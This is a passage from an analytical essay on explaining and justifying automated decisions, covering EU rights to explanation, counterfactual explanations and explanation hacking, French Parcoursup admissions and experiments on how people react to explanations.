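| AI Act, Article 86 | A decision based on the output of a listed high-risk AI system, with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights | Clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026, but the rules defining high-risk systems follow on 2 December 2027 |

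Under the GDPR, much depends on whether a human took part in the decision. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros for deactivating drivers' accounts automatically. The case began with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the CNIL, the French regulator, which cooperated in the case. Uber had suspended drivers temporarily on suspicion of fraud, and temporarily or permanently for low customer ratings. The Dutch authority classed these as automated decisions because no human had intervened.

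Uber disputes this and plans to appeal. It says it never automated permanent deactivations and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021 (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). The authority also found that Uber had not adequately informed the drivers. Neither finding settles whether customer ratings are a fair reason to end someone's work, and Uber could correct both problems without changing the ratings it requires. But the access rights had some effect, because the investigation grew out of drivers' attempts to obtain data about the decisions.

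The newer laws can apply even when a person makes the final decision. The Consumer Credit Directive applies whenever an assessment involves automated processing. It would probably not have helped CK, because a phone service that a customer pays for monthly does not generally count as credit. Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that people make on the basis of a system's output. It does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right, and Górski concludes that this excludes credit scoring. Article 86 should matter more to job applicants and students, whom the GDPR often fails to protect because a person approves the decision.

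The starting date for Article 86's right to an explanation has become unclear. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the main rules for listed high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter and was not postponed. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* also gives August 2026 as the Act's general start date. Formally, rejected job applicants therefore already have the right. But the right applies only if the system is high-risk, and the rules that define this category do not yet apply, so an employer could argue that no system qualifies before December 2027.

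The amended Act also exempts operators of high-risk systems that were already in use before the new date, unless the design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Read literally, the exemption would let a private employer keep using an old, unchanged hiring tool without ever having to give anyone an explanation under Article 86.

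### A regulatory fiction?

Górski doubts that rights of this kind help consumers much. Explainable AI grew out of developers' need to debug and improve their models, while consumers need knowledge they can act on. Lenders that pass technical output on to applicants may comply with the letter of the law without helping them understand the decision, which Górski calls a "regulatory fiction". Górski's remedy is to read the right broadly, so that it includes a legal justification. A lender would set out the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and argue how they support its decision.

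Górski, like Babic and colleagues, draws a comparison with judges. A Polish court that relies on an expert witness must give its own reasons, not just report that the expert has decided. By the same reasoning, a bank should not be able to answer a refused applicant by pointing to an agency's score. This seems right, and the phone operator never gave CK reasons of its own.

The evidence that technical explanations fail is less direct. In earlier studies that Górski co-wrote, lawyers saw passages of text that methods such as LIME and SHAP had marked as important to a model's classification. The lawyers were used to facts and chains of argument, and were unsure how to interpret the marked passages. A refused borrower would find "your two recent defaults counted most" easier to understand. The criticism also applies less to the CJEU's standard than to raw SHAP values, because the Court requires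 an explanation that the person can understand.

Górski's proposal also combines two things CK might want: knowledge she can act on and reasons she ought to accept. She can act on the sentence about her district if she is able to move, but that sentence does not justify the refusal.

If a justification replaced the explanation, it could also be a cover story of the kind Muralidharan and Savulescu discuss. Górski suggests that language models could draft justifications from a case file and the output of technical tools, with logical rules to guard against invented facts. The rules might keep the text consistent with the file, but the file may not show how the company reached its decision. CK had already received a reassuring account of her credit that did not fit the refusal. This gave the Vienna court reason to doubt the company, and a well-argued version of the account would have made the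 mismatch harder to notice.

The best reply to Górski is that an explanation can have real effect when another rule sets a standard for the decision. The Consumer Credit Directive sets such a standard by requiring lenders to assess borrowers on relevant and accurate information about their income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. This information must be necessary and proportionate to the loan. An applicant who learns that her address lowered her score can argue that an address is not information of this kind. The lender would then have to justify its use of addresses, even though Article 18(8) itself only entitled her to an explanation.

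## A rejected job applicant and what a counterfactual explanation can prove

The Court of Justice suggested that a counterfactual explanation might be enough in CK's case, and Huang and Grote describe such explanations as the standard way to help lay people understand automated decisions. Kyle Behm scored "red" on a personality test, and his father then filed a discrimination complaint. Behm had something close to a counterfactual explanation without using any software.

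Seven companies rejected Behm, an engineering student, for hourly jobs similar to work he had already done. Weber and Dwoskin's Wall Street Journal report *Are workplace personality tests fair?* describes the test at one of them, the supermarket chain Kroger. The test had about 80 personality questions, including whether applicants agreed with the statement "You are always cheerful". A Kroger employee told Behm that his red score meant he might ignore customers if he felt upset or angry. Employers that use such colour ratings rarely interview red applicants, so Behm could reasonably conclude that a better score would have got him further. That conclusion was enough to start a complaint, but it left most of his case unproved.

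### How software finds a counterfactual

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving people counterfactuals for any automated decision, favourable or not. Developers normally train a model by adjusting its weights until its outputs fit the known answers. To find a counterfactual, software keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the person's data instead. It looks for the altered data x′ that make this sum as small as possible:

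λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's actual data, x′ is the altered data, f(x′) is the model's output for x′, and y′ is the output the person wanted. The first term is large when f(x′) is far from y′, and the second is large when x′ is far from x. The software raises λ step by step until f(x′) is close enough to y′. Starting the search from different random points can produce several counterfactuals.

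The distance d has to make unlike things comparable, such as a year of experience and ten points on a test. Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each input by that input's median absolute deviation, the median gap between people's values and the middle value, and add up the results. A large change in an input that varies widely can therefore add little to the distance. Minimizing this distance also tends to leave most inputs unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

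Researchers tested counterfactual explanations on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. In early runs, the software suggested fractional races and impossible grade averages such as −1.6. It gave usable answers after they weighted the distance between the real and hypothetical student and restricted race to its two recorded values. For one Black student, the network would have predicted an average grade if the student had been white and had scored 33.5 instead of 28 on the exam. This answer revealed, without anyone interpreting the network's 941 weights, that the prediction depended on race.

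A rejected applicant doesn't need access to the model's internals to receive a counterfactual explanation. Software can also find one without that access, by submitting altered applications and observing the outputs. For neural networks, the search is usually faster when it uses the model's gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the input, but the company can run this search itself without disclosing them.

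### One rejection, four true counterfactuals

In a hypothetical example, an employer's model adds up half of an applicant's personality test result (out of 100), 5 points for each year of shop experience and 1 point for each hour a week she can work. It deducts 10 points if she is over 50 years old. Applicants who score at least 50 points get an interview. One applicant, who is over 50 years old, has a test result of 40, two years' experience and 20 free hours a week. Her score is 20 + 10 + 20 − 10 = 40, so the employer rejects her. The median absolute deviations in this example are 16 test points, 2 years and 5 hours.

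| Change to her application | New score | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Four years' experience instead of two | 50 | 2 ÷ 2 = 1 |
| A test result of 60 instead of 40 | 50 | 20 ÷ 16 = 1.25 |
| 30 free hours instead of 20 | 50 | 10 ÷ 5 = 2 |
| Aged 50 or under | 50 | Left out of the search, because she cannot change it |

Each of these changes would have got her an interview, and so would some combinations, such as a test result of 50 with three years' experience. The software reports the extra experience because that change has the shortest distance. If experience varied half as much among the other applicants, its distance would be 2 and the software would report the test result instead, even though she and the model were the same.

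Huang and Grote call this the Rashomon problem, after the film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same event. They argue that a rejected applicant should be able to rely on any true counterfactual, not only the nearest, because there is no neutral way to measure which change is smallest. In this example, only the counterfactual about her age gives her a strong reason to complain.

### Getting the next job or disputing the last decision

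The employer may have left age out of the search for an innocent reason, because an applicant cannot act on advice to be younger. An applicant who seeks recourse takes the rejection as correct, trusts the employer's advice and asks what she can do to succeed next time. An applicant who contests the decision believes it was wrong. Contestation is adversarial, because an employer that turns out to have made a mistake may lose trust or face legal claims. The most useful evidence is often that the decision depended on race, sex or age, which the applicant cannot easily change, so a filter that keeps advice practical can remove the evidence of discrimination. Huang and Grote conclude that the features relevant to recourse and contestation barely overlap, and that one counterfactual will therefore rarely serve both purposes.

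Behm's test result is an exception, since he could have changed his answers and also had grounds to object to the test. He told Weber and Dwoskin that he could have lied to seem more agreeable but did not think it ethical. Freiesleben and colleagues say recourse should change the facts as well as the decision. For example, a borrower who pays off debts gets the loan and also becomes more likely to repay it. Lying on the test would have got Behm an interview without making him any better with customers.

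Even honest advice can fail, because the basic search treats inputs as independent. In the example, a 49-year-old with 40 points who spent two years gaining experience would still have 40, because the 10 points earned for experience would be cancelled by the 10 lost for turning 51. Advice can also go out of date when many people follow it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* describes how their new data can shift the model's threshold when the company refits it, so people who followed the advice may be rejected again. Wachter and colleagues suggest that companies could contractually promise to honour a counterfactual for a fixed period. This would protect applicants if the model were refitted, but not if the advice was bad to begin with.

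### Ruling out discrimination

A counterfactual in which only a person's race changes is evidence that the decision depended on race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that doesn't mention race is not evidence that race was irrelevant. Likewise, if the applicant over 50 receives a counterfactual that mentions only her experience, she has no evidence that her age was irrelevant.

*Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions* (2023) makes the more hopeful argument that explanations matter to people as evidence that a past decision was fair, and that counterfactuals can provide this evidence. A decision looks fairer if the applicant could have changed it through something under her control, and if changing an irrelevant trait would have made no difference. But the applicant in the example could have got an interview by having more experience, even though the model penalised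 her for her age. Showing that she had some control is therefore weak evidence of fairness unless the employer also shows that irrelevant traits made no difference.

Showing this takes many counterfactuals. Huang and Grote describe a model in which a rejected applicant would still not have got an interview if only her race were changed to white, or only her sex to male, but would have got one if both were changed. Someone who checked race and sex separately would miss this. With n yes-or-no traits, there are 2ⁿ − 1 ways to change at least one of them, which is 3 for two traits, 1,023 for ten and more than a million for twenty.

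For ten traits, a computer can quickly score all 1,023 altered applications, so this growth need not be the serious problem that Huang and Grote consider it. But no applicant could use 1,023 explanations, so the employer or an outside auditor would have to run the tests and report any change that reversed the decision. Even a complete set of tests would miss discrimination through proxies. If a model relies on postcodes in a segregated city, changing an applicant's recorded race may have no effect.

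Behm's case has a similar gap. He had not told Kroger about his bipolar disorder, and the law did not require him to. If his diagnosis was not among the model's inputs, nobody could test whether changing it would change the decision. A counterfactual could link the rejection to his test result, but he would need other evidence to link the result to his disorder.

### Explanation hacking

An employer that knows about the age deduction can truthfully tell the applicant that she needed two more years' experience. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call this kind of choice explanation hacking and argue that it undermines the ethical case for explanations meant to provide recourse (*Explanation Hacking*, 2024). Such advice also implies that the applicant should change, even when the fault lies in the decision.

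Profit, as well as avoiding blame, could be a motive for choosing one explanation over another. *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities* proposes a platform that would earn money by combining explanations with automated advertising. Such a platform could have a reason to tell a rejected applicant about a skill that an advertiser teaches rather than about a fault in the decision.

An experiment in *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision* (Zhou and Joachims, 2023) suggests how much freedom a dishonest institution has. Using the records of about 6,000 defendants scored by COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending, Zhou and Joachims built a deliberately racist system that classified people as high or low risk by race. A second program defended each result with a statistic about people who shared up to two of the defendant's features, such as the charge and the number of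 earlier convictions. The statistic could not mention race, sex or age, and anyone could check it against public data.

The program found such a defence for 88 per cent of the racist system's decisions, compared with 91 per cent for COMPAS's own predictions. In 68 per cent of cases it could have defended either result. The standard was lenient because the program could try many features and report whichever passed a significance test. The defences were also statistical justifications, not counterfactuals. But people who saw only their own case would have had little chance of telling the racist system from the real one.

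Sullivan and Kasirzadeh want explanations to provide understanding instead of recourse. Huang and Grote reply that the main reason for a decision may still not be the one an applicant needs. Even if limited experience lowered her score more than her age did, she can object that she would have got an interview if she had been younger.

### When the complaint is that the prediction was wrong

Some applicants accept the factors a model uses but believe it has misjudged them. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model classes as at high risk of chronic fatigue. According to the counterfactual explanation, he would not be at high risk if he ate meat. Vegan diets often contain less iron, and iron deficiency can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder, and people with it tend to have too much iron, so the usual link between a vegan diet and fatigue does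 not apply to him. The model may be right about 95 per cent of patients, but Yaojun has a reason to think it is wrong about him.

The applicant could make this argument only if he knew about diet, iron and his own condition. The argument also proves less than Huang and Grote suggest, because discrediting the grounds for a prediction does not show that the prediction is false. Thalassaemia itself often causes anaemia and tiredness, so the model's prediction could still be right, for a reason the model did not use.

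Their other example is Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because her recorded debts are too high for her income. The cause could be a clerical error, old data or a mistake in the formula. If the bank tells her what debt-to-income ratio would have been low enough, she can calculate that hers is already lower. But the bank might instead have told her that she needed a larger deposit, and she would have learned nothing about the error. Huang and Grote sensibly recommend asking applicants to check their records rather than relying on counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues have in mind companies that hold thousands of items about a person, where a counterfactual can at least suggest which to check first.

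Freiesleben and colleagues prove a more general limit. They take a decision-maker's own standards as given and ask what would show that a decision fails to meet them. Suppose a counterfactual shows that an almost identical applicant would have got an interview. If two people so alike should get the same decision, one of the two decisions must be wrong, but it could be the other applicant's. Sometimes treating similar people differently is justified, as when a lender accepts an 18-year-old and refuses a 17-year-old.

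They reach similar results for LIME and for Anchors, which looks for facts about a person that almost guarantee the same decision in similar cases. For example, if LIME's output indicates that asking for a larger loan raises the chance of approval, the model has probably made a wrong decision about someone with a similar application, but this doesn't prove that it was wrong about the applicant herself.

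They argue that other evidence can justify reversing a decision. An employer could train 100 equally good models that differ only in reasonable or arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers used in training. If 60 reject an applicant and 40 would interview her, at least 40 are wrong about her, whichever decision is correct. This seems a good reason for reconsidering her application but a weak one for automatically reversing the rejection, since most of the models reject her. A factual error whose correction would change the result is a stronger reason for reversal.

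An applicant can also offer evidence that the model did not use. Behm said that his disorder had never been a problem in his earlier jobs and that his references would have confirmed this. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, if predictions are as good as the evidence allows, adding evidence never increases the expected number of mistakes. But a model trained on test results cannot use a reference from a former manager, so Behm would have had to persuade a person.

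These findings are less damaging to counterfactuals than they first appear. Freiesleben and colleagues ask what would overturn a decision, while Huang and Grote ask only for enough evidence of a possible error to trigger a review. The proofs are also about mistaken predictions, and Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set ethical objections aside. The applicant over 50 objects to losing points for her age, so she does not have to show that she would have been good at the job. A counterfactual can establish that she would have got the interview without the deduction. The employer might still have a lawful reason for the deduction, but it would have to give that reason.

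### Letting applicants ask the questions

Huang and Grote propose letting applicants choose which changes to test and giving them several attempts. The applicant over 50 could resubmit the same application with her age changed to 45, and that single query would reveal the deduction. Freiesleben and colleagues also recommend limited access of this kind, mainly so people can see whether correcting their data would change the result.

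Queries have to be limited because unlimited access might let someone reconstruct the model or infer other people's private data. An applicant with ten queries cannot test all 1,023 combinations, and she may not know where to start. Huang and Grote compare her to a patient with an unexplained headache, who knows all her own habits but not which ones matter. They suggest publishing the features that matter most to the model on average, and giving applicants a case worker with legal, statistical and specialist knowledge. A case worker who heard about Behm's diagnosis could have suggested testing the effect of his personality score.

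This would cost far more than sending out one automatic sentence, as Huang and Grote admit. The employer would also have to keep a copy of the model as it was on the day of the decision. An employer willing to hide an age deduction might run the queries on a cleaned-up version, so someone independent would need to check that the model being queried was the same as the one used for the decision. Even so, letting applicants ask the questions protects better against explanation hacking than asking employers to choose their explanations fairly.

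### Whether the test had anything to do with the job

Queries could have shown only how Behm's test result affected the decision, not whether the test measured anything that mattered in a supermarket. To make his case, he also needed evidence that his disorder had lowered the result and that it did not make him worse at the work. His record in similar jobs supported the second point. The same counterfactual would help another applicant with the same score much less if an illness had affected their work.

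The companies that sold the test held most of the evidence about it. According to Weber and Dwoskin, academic studies had found at most a small connection between individual personality traits and performance, although one psychologist they interviewed thought that measures of conscientiousness had some predictive value. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency investigating Behm's complaints, was trying to obtain internal validity studies from Kronos, which administered Kroger's test, but Kronos was opposing this. A lawyer at the agency said that an employer that excludes someone because of test results affected by an impairment has to defend its use of the test. Behm's counterfactual could help to show that Kroger had to make such a defence, but the defence would have to rely on evidence about the job.

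People can sometimes demand such a defence without a counterfactual, because applicants can see the test questions. In Rhode Island, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed a charge against the pharmacy chain CVS over a hiring test in which applicants had to say whether they agreed that "many people cannot be trusted". The ACLU argued that such questions could discriminate against people with certain mental impairments. State regulators found probable cause to think CVS might have broken the law, and in 2011 the company removed the questions and settled without admitting wrongdoing. Kroger later cut its test to 12 personality statements and added more questions about hypothetical situations at work.

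## French university admissions, where the matching algorithm is known and rejected applicants still object

The companies that tested Kyle Behm kept most of the evidence about the test to themselves. French university admissions are far more open. The state publishes the algorithm that matches applicants to courses, and a patient applicant could work through it by hand. In 2026, 1,046,000 people applied through the national platform, according to a booklet from Parcoursup (2026). Some rejected applicants still find the result unjust, and they object mostly to the step before the matching, in which each course ranks its applicants.

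### From lotteries to rankings

Traditionally, anyone who passed the baccalauréat, the school-leaving exam, could go to university, although some institutions selected their students. From 2009 to 2017, applicants ranked up to 24 courses on a platform called Admission Post-Bac (APB). When a non-selective degree had too many applicants, APB gave priority to those from the local education district, then to those who had ranked the course highest, and broke any remaining ties by drawing lots. *Preference Reasoning in Matching Procedures* (2017) reports that 190 programmes resorted to random choice in 2015.

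A ministry circular of April 2017 provided for these lotteries (Mizzi, 2023, *Parcoursup, un dispositif contesté*). That December the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, found that the lotteries lacked a legal basis. A law of March 2018 replaced APB with Parcoursup, under which a committee for each oversubscribed course ranks the applicants. Unlike a lottery loss, a low rank implies that somebody had a reason for it that was about the applicant, and she can ask what it was.

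### Deferred acceptance, step by step

Both platforms build on deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. The procedure uses each applicant's ranking of the courses, each course's ranking of the applicants, and the number of places. Mathieu (2022), in *Algorithmes et transformation des processus des administrations*, describes it as a daily routine. In the morning, each course offers its free places to the next applicants on its list. At noon, each applicant keeps her best offer so far and refuses the others. In the evening, each course counts the places freed by refusals. The routine ends when no course has both a free place and an applicant left to ask.

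Suppose law and psychology have one place each, and Amina, Basile and Clara apply for both. Amina prefers psychology, while Basile and Clara prefer law. The courses rank them as follows:

| Course | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Amina | Basile | Clara |
| Psychology | Amina | Clara | Basile |

1. On the first morning, both courses make Amina an offer.
2. At noon she keeps psychology and refuses law.
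3. On the second morning, law offers its free place to Basile.
4. Basile keeps the offer. Both courses are full, so the procedure ends and Clara has no place.

Acceptance is "deferred" because an applicant who keeps an offer can still drop it if a better one arrives. The procedure also guarantees that if Clara prefers a course to where she ended up, that course has filled its places with people it ranked above her, since otherwise it would have reached her on its list.

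Given the two rankings, this fully explains Clara's result. Psychology's place went to Amina and law's to Basile, and each was ranked above Clara for that place. But if law had ranked Clara second and Basile third, the same procedure would have given her the place and left him without one. Perhaps law counted only grades, and Basile's were slightly better, while Clara had spent a summer working for a solicitor. She could check every step of the matching and still have no reason to think that grades alone should have decided who got the place.

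### How Parcoursup departs from the textbook

Applicants to Parcoursup do not rank their choices when they apply. Under APB, applicants could lose a place by ranking honestly, because oversubscribed degrees used the rankings to decide between them. Clara, who preferred law, could have lost a place in psychology to someone who had listed psychology first. On Parcoursup, the committees do not see an applicant's other choices. Courbon and Gumbs (2026) add in their parliamentary review, *Mission flash sur Parcoursup*, that leaving choices unranked is meant to stop applicants from censoring themselves.

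Applicants do not rank their choices, so a computer cannot work out at once which offers they would keep. They decide for themselves, usually within two days of each offer, and can hold one offer while they wait for others. In 2026 the main round ran from 2 June to 11 July. The booklet uses the example of Sophie, who is ranked 30th for a course with 20 places. Nine of the first 20 people refuse their offers and three of the nine waiting ahead of Sophie withdraw, so she gets an offer two days later. She can see her rank, her place in the queue and the rank of the last person to get an offer the year before. She can work out from these figures why she had to wait, but not why the course ranked her 30th.

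Rankings have since returned in a limited form. Parcoursup (2025) already asked applicants to rank the choices for which they were still waiting. In 2026 they had to do so between 5 and 8 June, and the platform deleted any choice they left unranked. If an offer then arrives for someone's second choice, she keeps waiting for her first but loses the third and all those below it. According to Parcoursup's *Classer ses vœux en attente* (2026), this ranking is hidden from the courses and does not affect anyone's place in a queue.

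Offers also do not always follow the committee's order. Scholarship holders must make up a minimum share of the applicants who receive offers, and some courses must also favour local residents. The ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur's *Document de présentation des algorithmes de Parcoursup* (2021) gives an example with a minimum of 25 per cent, in which the committee has ranked three scholarship holders third, seventh and 17th. The algorithm fills the offer list from the top. Whenever the share of scholarship holders would otherwise fall below the minimum, it adds the highest-ranked one remaining. The three move up to first, fifth and ninth, and the applicant the committee ranked first drops to second. Courses can also make more offers than they have places because they expect some people to refuse.

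### What the state publishes

The 2018 law required the ministry to publish the national algorithm. In reply to a question in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, the ministry said it released the code on 21 May 2018, shortly before the first offers. The published code calculates the order of calls and sends out the offers. The code for the whole application remains private. A Paris court refused an association's request for it on the ground that publication would expose security weaknesses, according to a member of the Assemblée nationale who later complained about the refusal.

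L'Opinion's *Parcoursup, désincarnation et bataille juridique* (2022) reports that the dispute continued after publication, with unions and parents' groups spending the next four years in legal action over the "local algorithms" that institutions use to sort applicants. Committees may receive thousands of files, and Courbon and Gumbs found that they generally use such tools, especially to make a first selection.

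The students' union UNEF asked universities for these algorithms, and they refused. Its lawyer, Paul Mathonnet, argued that choosing a formula is not part of deliberating about candidates, so disclosing the formula would not reveal any deliberations (AEF info's *QPC Parcoursup* (2020)). The constitutional court instead accepted parliament's view that the criteria and methods could not be separated from the assessment of each application, and that secrecy protected the independence of the teaching staff (Conseil constitutionnel's *Decision no. 2020-834 QPC of 3 April 2020* (2020)).

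The court nevertheless limited this secrecy. A rejected applicant can ask for the criteria and methods used to assess her application, including the weights of the general criteria, and for the educational reasons for the decision. After each round, every institution must also publish the criteria it used and report how far it relied on algorithms. The ruling does not require institutions to publish the algorithms themselves, although UNEF's *Parcoursup* (2020) announced that they would have to be made public.

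Official slides from Parcoursup (2026) give the court's view some support. Committees refine the advertised criteria, including their weights, based on the applications they receive. A committee that does this is already partly judging the applicants, but no applicant can know the exact weights when applying. Mathonnet's argument is stronger where a committee reuses the same formula every year, since the formula then doesn't depend on the current applications.

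The ministry told the Assemblée nationale that courses publish more than 11,000 reports on their criteria each year. Courbon and Gumbs still found it hard to see how courses rank applicants, and noted that courses often use criteria beyond those they advertise. They recommend publishing the local algorithms and any criterion that eliminates an applicant outright. This seems right, because if a course uses a criterion it has not disclosed, an applicant may understand the matching perfectly and still be wrong about why she was ranked 30th.

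### Four models of explanation and justification

Tajouri and colleagues use French admissions to test a framework with four models, each of which can serve as an explanation or as a justification. They base the models on the work of the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that an action can be rational because it rests on a sound grasp of the facts, complies with norms, is a sincere expression or is part of a shared search for the best argument. They also adopt the legal theorist Chaïm Perelman's view that people argue to win the reasoned agreement of a particular audience, and that no argument is binding in itself.

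| Model | As an explanation | As a justification |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Describes correctly how the system produced the result | Shows that the system meets scientific and technical standards |
| Norm-oriented | Identifies the legal or moral norms that shaped the design | Shows that the system or its result complies with a norm, whether or not the designers had it in mind |
| Expressive | Reports faithfully the motives and values behind the designers' choices | Appeals to motives and values that the recipient shares |
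| Communicative | Exchanges arguments until the recipient understands the system | Exchanges arguments until the recipient can accept the decision as legitimate, even if it goes against her |

The ministry defends Parcoursup on technical grounds, saying that its algorithm is fairer and more advanced than APB's. Tajouri and colleagues argue that this fails even as an explanation for applicants, who want to know things such as which courses are worth trying. It would be more accurate to say that the ministry explains the matching well, but that applicants are troubled by something else.

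The norm-oriented justification for Parcoursup is that it complies with the law. Rejected applicants rarely deny this, but they appeal to a different norm, that a good student deserves the course of her choice. If 400 good students want the same 20 places, no procedure can satisfy that norm for all of them. Tajouri and colleagues treat the applicants' disappointment as a failure of justification, but some of these applicants may already have had reasons they ought to accept.

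Universities sometimes give reasons that applicants are right to reject. *Comment j'ai traîné mon université en justice* (Allouch and Espagno-Abadie, 2024), a study of people who contested admissions decisions, quotes a university administrator on a typical complaint. A psychology student with an average of 15 out of 20 applies for a master's degree, and the university refuses her for an "insufficient level". It would be truer, and easier for her to accept, to say that her level is fine but there are too few places and other applicants have better files.

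On the expressive model, the institutions value efficient matching, while families want someone to recognise what their child has achieved. One mother complained that everyone hides behind the platforms and algorithms. An applicant to medical studies wrote that officials had told him on the phone that the algorithm alone was responsible for his rejections, and that with no other information he felt he had suffered discrimination. But Parcoursup tells applicants in its own slides that the algorithm does not examine their files. If his account is right, the officials gave him a false explanation when he wanted a justification.

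Tajouri and colleagues find no communicative explanation or justification, because applicants have almost no chance to discuss a decision with the people who made it. They consider the communicative model the most promising, but it has a serious drawback here because some applicants want a conversation so that they can argue their way in. Each one who succeeds takes a place from someone else, perhaps someone with a better file who did not know she could argue. Allouch and Espagno-Abadie found that contesting a decision requires money, contacts and familiarity with procedure, which favours better-off families.

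### Reasons chosen because they sound acceptable

Tajouri and colleagues call a justification strategic when an institution gives reasons it expects the recipient to accept instead of its true reasons, as the company with the address filter did. This differs from a norm-oriented justification that cites a norm the designers never considered. If a course ranks applicants by grades to save time, its staff can honestly say that they applied the same standard to everyone, but not that they weighed everyone's motivation.

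Their clearest French example comes from admission to master's degrees, which has a separate platform, Monmaster. According to Tajouri and colleagues, the rules forbid selecting master's students by grades, but the head of one law programme said the programme does so anyway. The platform then records a "satisfactory level" for rejected applicants and an "excellent level" for admitted ones. These labels look like assessments of the person and hide the use of grades.

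They also describe a student who wanted to become a notary and was refused a place in the second year of a master's in notarial law. She felt that the university had ignored her career plan, her motivation and her internships in the profession. Tajouri and colleagues call her record very respectable. Allouch and Espagno-Abadie, who call her Diane, describe her as an initially average student whose path the university considered too uneven. Telling Diane that her path was too uneven would have explained the refusal, but to justify it, the university would also have had to say why this should count for more than her experience of the work. She had reason to ask for that justification, because the platforms invite students to set out a career plan but the selection relies on their overall averages.

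### How many people object, and to what

Tajouri and colleagues report about 23,000 appeals a year over Parcoursup (23,000 in 2018, 25,000 in 2019 and 23,400 in 2023). This figure is a poor measure of how many people find their refusal unjustified, because people can appeal to get a place without disputing how any course ranked them. The appeals go to regional commissions that look for places for applicants who have no offer. In 2025 the commissions helped 22,235 people, and by the end of September only 38 school-leavers among them still had no offer.

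In a 2023 poll by Ifop, 83 per cent of respondents found Parcoursup stressful, but the short deadlines and the June exams could account for much of that. A 2019 survey asked more directly about fairness, and 27 per cent of students called the platform unfair. That is a large minority, though their complaints differed.

Few disputes reach the courts. Of the 173 first-instance judgments on admissions that Allouch and Espagno-Abadie collected for 2016 to 2023, 136 concerned master's degrees and only 10 concerned Parcoursup. The students won 63 of the 173. The researchers also read 150 complaints to the Défenseur des droits, the national ombudsman. Of these, 94 were about having no offer, not getting the desired course or being unable to repeat a year, and only nine were about technical faults. In interviews, families largely accepted Parcoursup and the principle of selection. They questioned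 how staff had used the system, and often compared their child with a classmate who had got in. One file contained a spreadsheet of both students' marks since the age of about 15.

Tajouri and colleagues base their diagnosis on documents and on Allouch and Espagno-Abadie's research, and did not interview applicants or test any justification on them. That research included 80 interviews, half with applicants and parents and half with professionals. Allouch and Espagno-Abadie chose people who had contested a decision, and the families were mostly middle or upper class. The research is good evidence of what such people object to, but it cannot show how most rejected applicants feel or whether a better answer would satisfy them.

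### What universities can realistically answer

Universities say they lack the staff to explain each decision individually. A single department may receive between 500 and 1,000 requests a year, many within a short period, and lecturers are not used to answering them. Legal departments therefore draft standard answers, partly to avoid lawsuits. The head of one psychology department was uneasy about relying on grades rather than motivation, but called it "more practical and more protective for teaching teams".

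At 20 minutes each, 1,000 replies would take 333 hours, or more than nine 35-hour weeks. But most applicants to a course have the same questions about what the committee counted, how much each item weighed and why it chose those items. A committee could write the answers once and send them to everyone, with each applicant's own marks on the criteria. If motivation counts for nothing because nobody has time to assess it, the committee could say so too, and applicants could stop writing letters that no one will use. Courbon and Gumbs recommend abolishing motivation letters for most courses.

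Staff could then reserve individual conversations for applicants who report an error or a circumstance that the criteria do not cover. The administrator who described the psychology student said that appeals already work roughly this way, since a committee changes its decision only if it learns something new or finds a mistake. Applicants who have never seen the criteria are unlikely to spot a mistake or know what new information to offer.

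## Experiments on how people react to explanations and justifications of decisions about them

Experiments can test whether a better answer would satisfy people such as the rejected Parcoursup applicants, at least for imagined decisions. Researchers keep the decision the same, change only what participants read about it, and ask them how fair the decision seems, how much they trust it or whether they would appeal. Their responses show what people will accept, which may differ from what is justified.

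### Reduced to a percentage

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, invented people who had lost out to an automated decision. One of them, Sarah, is a 35-year-old driver whose insurer's model has denied her the cheapest premium. The insurer explains this in one of four styles:

- **Input influence**, a kind of feature attribution, puts plus or minus signs next to each fact about her to show how it affected her predicted chance of an accident.
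- **Sensitivity**, a counterfactual explanation, tells her that she would have qualified if no more than 10 per cent of her driving took place at night.
- **Case-based** explanation describes Claire, a similar customer who had an accident the following year.
- **Demographic** explanation gives statistics, such as that 26 per cent of drivers who regularly travel at night qualified.

Nineteen people came to a lab in Britain and thought aloud about 15 such cases, which also covered loans, promotions, overbooked flights and frozen bank accounts. One participant objected that a decision was "simply reducing a human being to a percentage". Another complained that there was no sense of negotiation. But some participants readily accepted a refusal if the person could have avoided it by, for example, asking for a smaller loan.

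Binns and colleagues then ran two online studies. In the first, 325 people each saw a single style of explanation or none, and the style made little difference to how fair they found the decisions. In the second, 65 people each saw all four styles applied to the same person. Here the style did matter, and people rated decisions with case-based explanations the least fair. Most affected people receive only one explanation, so the first study is probably closer to their situation, although someone who applies to several lenders may be able to compare.

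People ought to find a decision less fair when the institution's explanation reveals a weak reason for it, so the low ratings do not show that case-based explanations failed. Claire's accident is a poor reason to charge Sarah more, and one participant in the lab noticed the same problem with a similar pair of employees. But the insurer's model had learned from thousands of drivers, so the explanation may also have made the grounds for the decision look weaker than they were.

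### A rule, or a rule applied to the case

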